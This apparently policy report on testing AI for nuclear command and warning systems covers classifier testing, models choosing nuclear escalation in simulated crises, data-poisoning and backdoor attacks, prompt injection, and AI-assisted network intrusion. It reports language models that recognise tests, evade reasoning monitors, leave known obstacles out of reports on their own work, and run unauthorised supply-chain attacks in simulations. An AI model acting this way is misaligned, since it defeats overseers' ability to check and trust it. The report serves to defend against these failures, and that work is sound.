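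Testers can probe distribution shift by retraining the classifier without one type of missile, testing it on that type, and repeating this for every type in the library. The worst result is a rough guide to how the classifier would handle a missile nobody has seen before. It is probably optimistic, since a new design may differ from the old ones more than they differ from each other.

Testers can also make conditions worse in steps, by adding cloud or removing satellites, until the classifier fails. If its performance declines gradually, users have some warning before it fails. If its performance drops suddenly, the classifier should be approved only for conditions much milder than those that caused the drop.

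Tests of the launch classifier should combine changes in conditions, because a classifier that works under heavy cloud, with a lost satellite or during 200 simultaneous launches may fail when all three occur together. A nuclear attack would change many conditions at once, and there might be no chance to correct the classifier afterwards. By contrast, developers can correct other military software after it fails in use. If a drone's image recogniser fails in snow, crews notice during the first winter and the contractor retrains it.

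### What mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It works well for the ordinary code around the classifier. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the display never shows "launch" when the sensor feed is missing, or that the raw readings always stay on screen. A proof about software assumes that the hardware works, so it would not rule out a failure like the one in 1980, when a chip turned zeros into 2s.

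Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network will keep the same label for a particular image after any change smaller than a certain size. The proof covers only slightly changed versions of an image that the testers already have, and it gets harder to compute as networks grow. Kapusta and colleagues write that typically no formal theory guarantees how a modern model will behave.

Even if AI makes proofs about software easier to write, nobody can prove that a classifier will recognise every launch, because the proof would need an exact mathematical description of what every launch looks like. The warning centre needs a trained classifier because nobody can write that description.

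### Testing the summary model

When the summary model condenses its 20 or so reports, testers have no single correct summary to compare the result with. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment notes that public measures of confabulation exist, but that testers have to use data relevant to the deployment, which may be highly sensitive. One advantage of secret reports is that they cannot have been in the model's training data. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 make poor test cases because the training data probably included how they ended.

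To test for confabulation, a grader splits each summary into statements and looks for each one in the reports. A statement with no source counts as an error even if it is true. The error limit should apply to whole pages. If 1 statement in 1,000 is invented and a page has 15 statements, about 1 page in 67 contains an invented statement.

Omissions are harder to find because a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to check. Experts therefore have to list what a summary must contain before they read it. They can also plant a fact in the source material, such as a report that one radar detected nothing, and count how often summaries include it when they move it from first place to twentieth or change its wording.

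More capable models are not necessarily less likely to omit important information. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's safety report, two models that OpenAI released in November 2026 were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception". This is only indirect evidence, because reporting on one's own work is a different task from summarising intelligence. Still, testers should repeat the omission tests on any replacement for the summary model, even if it scores higher on everything else.

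To test stability, graders compare the model's summaries of the same 20 reports across repeated runs, then with the reports reordered, and then with small wording changes. They check whether the summaries differ in their facts or in how serious they make the situation sound. Engineers can make repeated runs nearly identical by having the model always pick its most probable next word. This doesn't remove its sensitivity to order and wording, so graders would still need the other two comparisons.

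The time grading takes limits how low an error rate testing can demonstrate. If an expert spends half an hour on each page, the 3,000 error-free pages needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about 38 working weeks, with only one grader per page. A second language model could grade faster, but it may miss the same things the first one left out. The summary model will therefore almost certainly reach approval with a much weaker bound on its error rate than the classifier.

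### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Under the inventory, the summary model must not recommend anything, but other proposed tools would suggest courses of action to commanders. Several studies published in 2026 tested language models on this task. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported the most alarming results.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games in different scenarios, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

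In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war was rare, with two cases for GPT-5.2 and one for Gemini.

Some of this escalation was accidental. For nuclear-level moves, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate miscommunication or technical failure. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen less extreme nuclear actions. The 95% figure may also include games in which a side crossed the tactical threshold by accident.

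The rules also favoured escalation, because whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. No people played under the same rules, so it is unclear whether human players would have been more careful.

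*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look very different. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers by choosing from fixed options. The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers to the escalation scenarios, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

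Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the pressure of an opponent who was also escalating, and differences between models.

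GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in a board game, where the model advised the only side with nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of that game, but it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers in Jensen's study. Each figure mostly reflects the design of the test rather than a general tendency of GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons.

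The studies are more useful as evidence of how easily a model's answers change. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of Payne's open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. But a warning conference always has a deadline, so a test without one would be a poor guide to a model's behavior there.

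Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Averaged over the eight models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10% when it was advising the United States. The researchers don't call these differences between states bias, because some of them may reflect real doctrine.

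In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs in which it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. In English, it launched in 93% of runs when explicitly told to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese with the rest of the prompt still in English. Each figure is based on 30 runs, so by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the absence of launches in Japanese shows only that the true rate is probably below about 10%.

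None of these studies tested a system that a military would use, with its own instructions, documents and restrictions. Jensen and colleagues say that such systems need their own evaluation. Their study also lacks a human baseline, and its multiple-choice format leaves out options such as asking for more information. The results of these studies don't predict what a decision-support tool would recommend in a crisis. They do give good reason to reject a test that uses one wording and one run, and to test any tool that makes recommendations using the exact configuration that will go into service.

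### Models that recognise a test

The 3 ÷ *n* rule also assumes that the AI behaves in service as it did in the test, which has become doubtful for language models. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that it was being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, though the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without stating it.

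A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so testers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way in use. If the summary model completed 30,000 trials without a failure but recognised 90% of them as tests, a cautious tester would count only the other 3,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI wrote in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on awareness.

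This problem is especially bad in NC3 because no large nuclear attack has ever happened, so a language model that receives reports of 200 incoming missiles has good reason to treat them as an exercise. That weakens the test, and in a real attack the model could play down the reports because it took them for a drill. Testers should check for this by asking graders whether the model's summary makes the threat sound less serious than the reports do.

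Mixing test cases into live traffic would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it would be reckless in a warning centre. The false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack got into the live computer. It is safer to replay recorded traffic from ordinary days on an isolated copy of the system, with a few reports changed. This makes small tests realistic, but not tests of a full-scale attack.

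Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Anthropic's interpretability team also says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

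Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one that translates this activity into readable text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it helped them find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Their training method rewards descriptions that a second model can use to reconstruct the original activity. It does not directly reward faithfulness to that activity, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

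Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A framework should not use tools that still need this work as its main defence. If a tool detects that the summary model recognised a trial as a test, the tester can discount that trial. If it detects nothing, the tester gains little extra confidence in the trial, because the model may still have recognised the test.

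Interpretability is also unlikely to provide the complete explanation that Saltini's 2023 report made a condition for lifting a moratorium. Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

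The launch classifier has no concept of a test, so test awareness is not a concern. The closest problem is the traces that the simulator leaves in test data, which testers can measure and reduce.

### Recording the limits of use

The last step is to record what the tests covered and forbid any use outside it. Kapusta and colleagues' claim applies only within a defined scope, so somebody has to define that scope in terms a duty officer can check. For example, "at least three satellites reporting" can appear on a console as a green or red light, while "normal conditions" is too vague. The record should also name the exact version of the model and the settings and instructions the testers used, since changing any of them can change the results.

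For the two hypothetical systems, the main entries might look like this, with invented results.

| Entry | Launch classifier | Summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | No false alarms in 30,000 recorded harmless events | No inventions or serious omissions in 300 graded pages |
| What it shows, with 95% confidence | False alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, in similar conditions | Error rate below 1 in 100 pages, if the model behaves the same outside tests |
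| Weakest evidence | Missed attacks, which rest on simulation | Behaviour in a full-scale attack, which the model may take for an exercise |
| Approved conditions | Current satellites, at most one out of action | Up to 20 reports in English, with time for the officer to check the page |
| Outside those conditions | Display switches to the fixed-rule software | Officer briefs from the original reports |

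Makers of most military equipment can print the limits found in testing in a manual, but NC3 test results are secret, and operators may not have clearance for all of them. The framework should therefore require a short version of the test record at the operators' clearance level, including the weakest evidence.

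## Testing against tampering and attack

Component tests measure how often an AI makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. But an adversary who finds one input that fools the launch classifier can use it repeatedly, however rare such inputs are. The 30,000 clean trials that put the classifier's false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 provide no evidence of how it would handle an input they didn't include.

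A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model. It appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of backdoor research at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It warns that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing, so a classifier that contained one could still pass every component test.

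Section 1513 of the FY2026 act lists data poisoning, tampering and insiders among the threats that contractors' security must address. For NC3, a reviewer needs more specific questions. The table covers five things an adversary could target, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

| Target | Question for the reviewer | Evidence to demand | Usual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
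| Training data | Could anyone have added examples that teach a hidden behaviour? | The origin of every data set; tests of the model trained on the full mixture | Each supplier checks only its own data |
| Supply chain | Who could have altered the model, its code or its hardware before delivery? | A list of all suppliers and components; a rebuild of the model by a separate team | The list stops at a commercial model whose maker doesn't disclose its data |
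| Sensor inputs | Can an adversary make a launch look harmless, or the reverse? | Attacks by testers who know how the classifier works | Testers alter stored images, not what the satellite sees |
| Text that a language model reads | Can words in one report change how the model treats the others? | Summaries of the same reports with and without planted instructions | Testers try only the wordings they already know |
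| Stored weights | Is this the model that the testers approved, and who else has a copy? | A digital fingerprint of the file, checked at every start; access logs | The fingerprint also matches if the model was compromised before approval |

### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned examples an attacker has to add to a model's training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

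A supplier's assurance that 99.99% of its data is clean therefore means very little, because the other 0.01% of a data set that size could hold about 60 such attacks.

It is less clear how well the attack would work on a finished commercial model. Developers train their models further after this stage, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and a duty officer who saw it would go back to the original reports. But a summary that left out one radar whenever a certain phrase appeared would look normal, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents it would take to teach a model to do this.

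Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, "7". When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch to the training data, it called 60.5% of the patched digits 7s, but almost never made this mistake without the patch. In a language model, adding 20,000 clean examples raised the share of answers that showed an unwanted habit from 8.1% to 71.9% when prompts contained the trigger.

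Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example has the patch, nothing in the data links the wrong label to the patch in particular. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast needed to make that link.

The launch classifier's data come from several sources. A contractor's simulated launches could seem harmless when tested alone but produce a backdoor when combined with the government's own recordings. Reviewers should test the model trained on the final mixture, and test again whenever someone adds data, even clean data. The experiments on this effect used small models, so its size in a real warning system is unknown.

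### Searching a finished model for backdoors

IARPA's programme focused on finished models, because organisations often buy a model without seeing its training data. Test teams built models with and without backdoors, and research groups tried to tell them apart. Some groups looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which worked best on small models when there were other models to compare. Other groups worked backwards to find an input that would trigger the backdoor. This worked better on large models but took much more computing.

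Backdoor detectors can fail when a backdoor is unreliable. In a 2024 round of tests on language models, the four best detectors identified every backdoored model in the original test. Testers then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors' results.

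An adversary may be able to cause a false alarm with an unreliable backdoor, because the trigger has to work only once. If it worked one time in ten and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Hiding an attack of 200 missiles would require a more reliable backdoor, because the trigger would have to work on nearly all of them.

Newer tools have similar limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 language models that had fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's true false alarm rate could still be about one in five. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion weights, and the method has no formal guarantee. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural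 Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that, for a large class of networks, whoever trains the model can plant backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and who trained the model matters more. A government team with security clearances could retrain the launch classifier from scratch on data it had collected or checked. To test the scanner, the team could also train some copies with backdoors and count how many the scanner caught.

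The summary model's maker trained it mostly on public text, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet such outside data fully. They also report that nobody can yet be certain a model is clean after removing a backdoor. If reviewers find a backdoor in the summary model, they should reject the model rather than accept a repaired version.

### Manipulated inputs and stolen models

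An attacker who can't alter a model may still be able to change its inputs. An adversarial example is an input changed, often very slightly, to make a model err. Testers usually create these by editing stored images, which doesn't show whether an adversary could produce the same effect through cloud and at a satellite's distance. Tests with real heat sources would provide better evidence, but they are expensive and a rival's satellites might detect them.

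Some of these weaknesses arise without tampering. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts like planted backdoors. A launch classifier that relied on some background detail in its training recordings would have the same problem. An independent radar is a good safeguard because a trick that fools an infrared satellite is unlikely to fool the radar as well.

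Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it should only read as an instruction to follow. Cleared staff write the 20 or so reports that the summary model condenses, but those reports may quote intercepted messages or foreign news. Testers should plant an instruction in one quotation and check whether it changes how the model summarizes the other reports. They cannot try every wording, so it is also important to limit what the model can do. A successful injection could do far more damage through an agent with permission to send messages than through a model that can only write a one-page summary.

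Theft of the classifier's weights is a risk even if the original is untouched, because an adversary could practise attacks on the copy in private for months and use only the one that worked. A framework should treat a suspected theft as a reason to doubt the earlier test results.

### Red teams

Red-teaming is an authorised attack by a test team. In its memo on risk assessment, the Federation of American Scientists proposes simulating attacks under extreme conditions to see how the AI and its human operators behave. If a planted instruction makes the summary model leave out a radar, the team should record whether the duty officer notices within the one minute available, whom the officer tells and whether anyone returns to the original reports. Like other testers, the team must use an isolated copy of the system.

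Some test sessions should contain no attack, because officers who expect tampering may reject a true warning. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, 2023) ran a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. They also point out that an attacker who poisons data can benefit simply from the resulting doubt, which may leave leaders unable to decide.

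Few people have both the skill and the clearance for this work. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for its experience in attacking AI, and CDAO for its role in testing. STRATCOM would contribute its knowledge of how NC3 operates. Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is another good candidate because its staff formed one of the test teams in IARPA's programme. The Department of Energy's Mjölnir testbed measures how easily people can manipulate AI models or get them to leak data. It is meant for the energy industry, but a classified version could serve NC3.

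Many other specialists work at companies and universities and have no clearance. They could attack a stand-in that has the same design as the launch classifier but is trained on unclassified data. The cleared team could then try the successful attacks on the real classifier. This would miss weaknesses that come from the secret data.

The memo calls for testing against a range of known attacks, which should be the minimum. A red team that fails to break a system has not put an upper bound on the risk, because its attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy would try. Its report should state how many people took part, how long they had, what they knew about the system and which tools they used.

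### Attackers with better AI

The choice of testing tools now strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

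A red team that tested Zero Energy with only GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported no successful attacks, and an official could reasonably have approved the network on that evidence. A newer model's success would have made that approval worthless. In April, the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended AISI network did so in only 3 of 10 attempts. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

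Such attacks are also cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. Even if each attempt on a much harder network had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, provided the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the earlier ones.

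Zorz notes that Zero Energy had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, whereas a real NC3 network should have someone who responds to an attack. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The router mistake makes the result less impressive, but it also shows why networks should be tested as installed, since a review of the design can miss errors in how people set them up. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a company today, but military networks may well be more like it.

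Other evidence suggests that well-protected systems can still resist AI-assisted attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that these attacks exploited known weaknesses.

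None of this shows that an AI could break into NC3. But a security test is valid only against the attackers of its time, so a jump in AI capability should trigger a retest even if the network hasn't changed. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) similarly warns all organisations that AI progress "changes the risk calculus".

Defenders can buy the same tools, and a dozen runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A red team should confine such a model to an isolated copy of the system, and contractors who use one to write code for NC3 should treat it as a possible source of tampering.

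### What isolation prevents

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker on the internet cannot reach the launch classifier directly. It is also much harder to steal the weights or send commands to malicious code already inside. Partial separation gives less protection. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI agents that started from a compromised outer perimeter reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

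Even a complete air gap doesn't stop tampering before delivery or attacks by insiders. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious code that compromised Iranian centrifuge equipment despite an air gap, and they cite the 2020 SolarWinds hack as a warning about contractors. A backdoor in a model can work without an outside connection because its trigger can arrive in ordinary data. The classifier has to receive satellite signals and the summary model has to receive reports, so manipulated inputs can reach both through approved channels.

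Isolating a system from other networks makes security patches slower to install. Staff have to carry each update across by hand or send it through a controlled link, which gives an attacker another way in. Reviewers should therefore ask for a record of everything that crosses the gap, including maintenance laptops and new training data.

Wehsener and colleagues think it is probably best to "assume breach" even in NC3 and plan as if an intruder were already inside. For the launch classifier, this means keeping its backup, the older fixed-rule software, on separate hardware with different administrators and its own update route. If both ran on the same server, an intruder who corrupted the classifier could also disable the backup.

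## Testing with operators and in the whole warning system

An AI that passes every test in isolation can still fail in a warning centre. Component tests and red teams show how the AI behaves, but not what a tired duty officer will do with its output or whether information that would expose an error will reach that officer in time.

In two accidents in 2003, the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in an automated decision aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) on AI in NC3, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said the operators were only nominally in control because they did not understand the system they were running.

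Sometimes the fault is in the connections between systems. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The US military was using AI to suggest targets at the time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says the two main failures investigators found were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information. Testing the AI model alone would have revealed neither. In NC3, a notice of a planned Russian space launch could similarly sit in a database that is not linked to the launch classifier's display.

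### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

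People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, which probably understates how persuasive the advice was. If the advice was right half the time, it agreed with the person's first answer in about half the rounds, leaving no reason to change. People may therefore have changed their answer in as many as 46% of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

But giving way was often reasonable, because in the practice rounds people identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have scored 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public fairly represents the junior personnel who would do this task. That seems less true of a warning centre, where analysts have trained for the work and can look at the sensor data. The 23% figure is best used as a rough starting point for planning a trial with real crews.

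People with a moderate background in AI changed their answer in 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short AI course could therefore make officers more deferential to AI, by moving them from little knowledge to a moderate amount. This is uncertain because the experiment did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, but it is a good reason to test officers after their training instead of assuming that the training worked.

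Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised it by about 1.7 points. This second effect is small but awkward, because it suggests that approving a tool may itself make people check it less.

People can also trust AI too little. When the adviser was supposedly well tested, people followed a human more often than an AI, much like the tabletop players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise. A trial should therefore count both the correct outputs that crews reject and the wrong ones they accept.

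Language models may add to the problem by agreeing with their users. A February study from Princeton, reported by Defense One (2026), found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much like evidence that confirmed their existing views, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The summary model has less opportunity to do this because it writes one page and answers no questions. If officers could ask it follow-up questions, testers would need to record how confident they became as well as whether they were right.

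### What commanders believe and how long they have

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, a speech on 11 September, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acts on people's behalf. He thinks the public debate concentrates instead on the danger of giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

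He argues that a ban on AI launch authority is relatively easy to write because everyone can see what it forbids, but AI's influence is harder to find. A small error in an intelligence program can grow as other systems and analysts build on it, and in a crisis there may be no time to ask where a belief came from. STRATCOM acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, when General Cotton said that research must map cascading risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

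A week after Shanahan's speech, CNN reported an incident that fits his argument. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle (2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*).

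The account rests on four anonymous sources, and officials caught the error. But the error occurred even though the AI had no authority over any weapon and a human analyst was using it throughout. Officials also had more time to catch it than a missile warning allows. If the same report had reached a warning centre during an ambiguous alarm, it could have made a Chinese attack seem more likely.

The main opposing argument is that AI can give leaders more time. In the CSIS debate, the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro argued that if AI classifies a launch and works out the flight path faster, people have more of the missile's fixed flight time to think about the consequences. She would allow AI in almost all of NC3 except the automated release of weapons, but was much less keen on using generative AI to develop a nuclear response.

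How much a faster tool helps depends on what it replaces. The summary model would replace five minutes of skimming reports with a one-minute check of a page, giving the President 14 minutes instead of ten in the earlier 25-minute example. But the officer would save those four minutes by not reading the reports, and reading them is how someone would have caught a mistake. The launch classifier supports Mineiro's argument better because it sorts thousands of harmless events and still leaves analysts two minutes to examine anything suspicious.

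Scharre replied that a recommendation may only add noise if nobody knows whether to trust it. Officials from Pakistan, China and the Netherlands have also warned that AI is reducing the time available for decisions on the battlefield, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. AI cannot shorten a missile's flight, so their warning applies mainly to the conventional fighting that might come before a nuclear crisis. Even if AI gave a president four more minutes to decide after a launch, the president could already have lost days of decision time during that earlier fighting.

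AI can also strengthen human control without offering conclusions for people to accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests using it to flag, for human review, worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons, and to help confirm the identity of anyone entering a secure site. Agahi suggests using it to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment. In a warning conference, a model that only listed the points on which the 20 reports disagreed would probably be safer than one that wrote a smooth summary, because it would lead people to re-examine the evidence.

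### Measuring a human in the loop

Lin imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the national leader. A human would still be "in the loop", but would have only the information the AI provided. A framework has to replace "in the loop" with things testers can measure.

Testers can check whether the officer has enough time to question the AI's output and can see the underlying data, how often officers catch planted errors, and whether the crew can carry on if the AI stops.

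Before anyone runs an exercise, simple arithmetic can show that a design will fail. If the summary misstates one of the 20 reports and the officer has time to skim only four, the officer has a 20% chance of opening the misstated one. To reach 90%, the officer would have to skim 18 reports, which would take four and a half minutes at 15 seconds each.

A display that links each statement in the summary to a highlighted sentence in a report would help. An officer who takes four seconds per statement could check a page of 15 statements in a minute. This would catch invented statements but not omissions. The display could also list the reports that the summary doesn't use, so that the officer notices if one of them comes from a radar that detected nothing.

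The last measure, carrying on without the AI, matters more the longer a tool stays in service. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that relying on AI erodes it. They also worry that people who all use the same model lose the variety of views that would let someone notice its mistakes. Their argument draws on the military theorist Clausewitz rather than on an experiment. Testers can check whether intuition erodes by switching the AI off for crews who have used it for a year and comparing them with crews who never had it.

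### An exercise for the summary model

Each crew in this exercise consists of the duty officer, an analyst, and a senior officer who plays the commander of NORAD and judges whether an attack is in progress. Crews work on an isolated copy of the system in the last hours of a night shift, so that they are tired. The conference starts at a fixed time whether or not the crew is ready.

Each crew goes through 12 scenarios over several nights. The duty officer briefs from the original reports in four scenarios, from an accurate summary in another four, and from a summary with a planted error in the last four. Each group of four has two real attacks and two false alarms. Testers shuffle the order of the scenarios and change their grouping from crew to crew, so that a hard scenario doesn't always fall in the same group.

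The planted errors should be serious enough to change the commander's judgement and should resemble mistakes the model made in its component tests. About half should be omissions. Crews know the model can be wrong, but nobody tells them how often. Each crew then does one extra run in which the model stops working halfway through.

Testers count a run as wrong if the senior officer calls a false alarm an attack or dismisses a real attack. They count "too early to say" separately, because it may be the right answer for a few minutes. They also record how long each crew takes, to check whether the model saves time.

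Someone outside the team that wants the model has to set the pass marks before the first run. With 50 crews, there would be 200 flawed pages and 200 accurate ones, and the marks might look like this:

| Measure | How testers measure it | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to question the output | The officer traces a statement that testers choose to its source within the minute | 9 in 10 attempts |
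| Access to the data | Testers log whether the original reports are available and whether anyone opens them | Available in every run, opened in 8 out of 10 |
| Planted errors caught | The officer corrects or withholds a flawed page | At least 188 of 200 |
| Correct pages rejected | The officer withholds an accurate page | No more than 20 of 200 |
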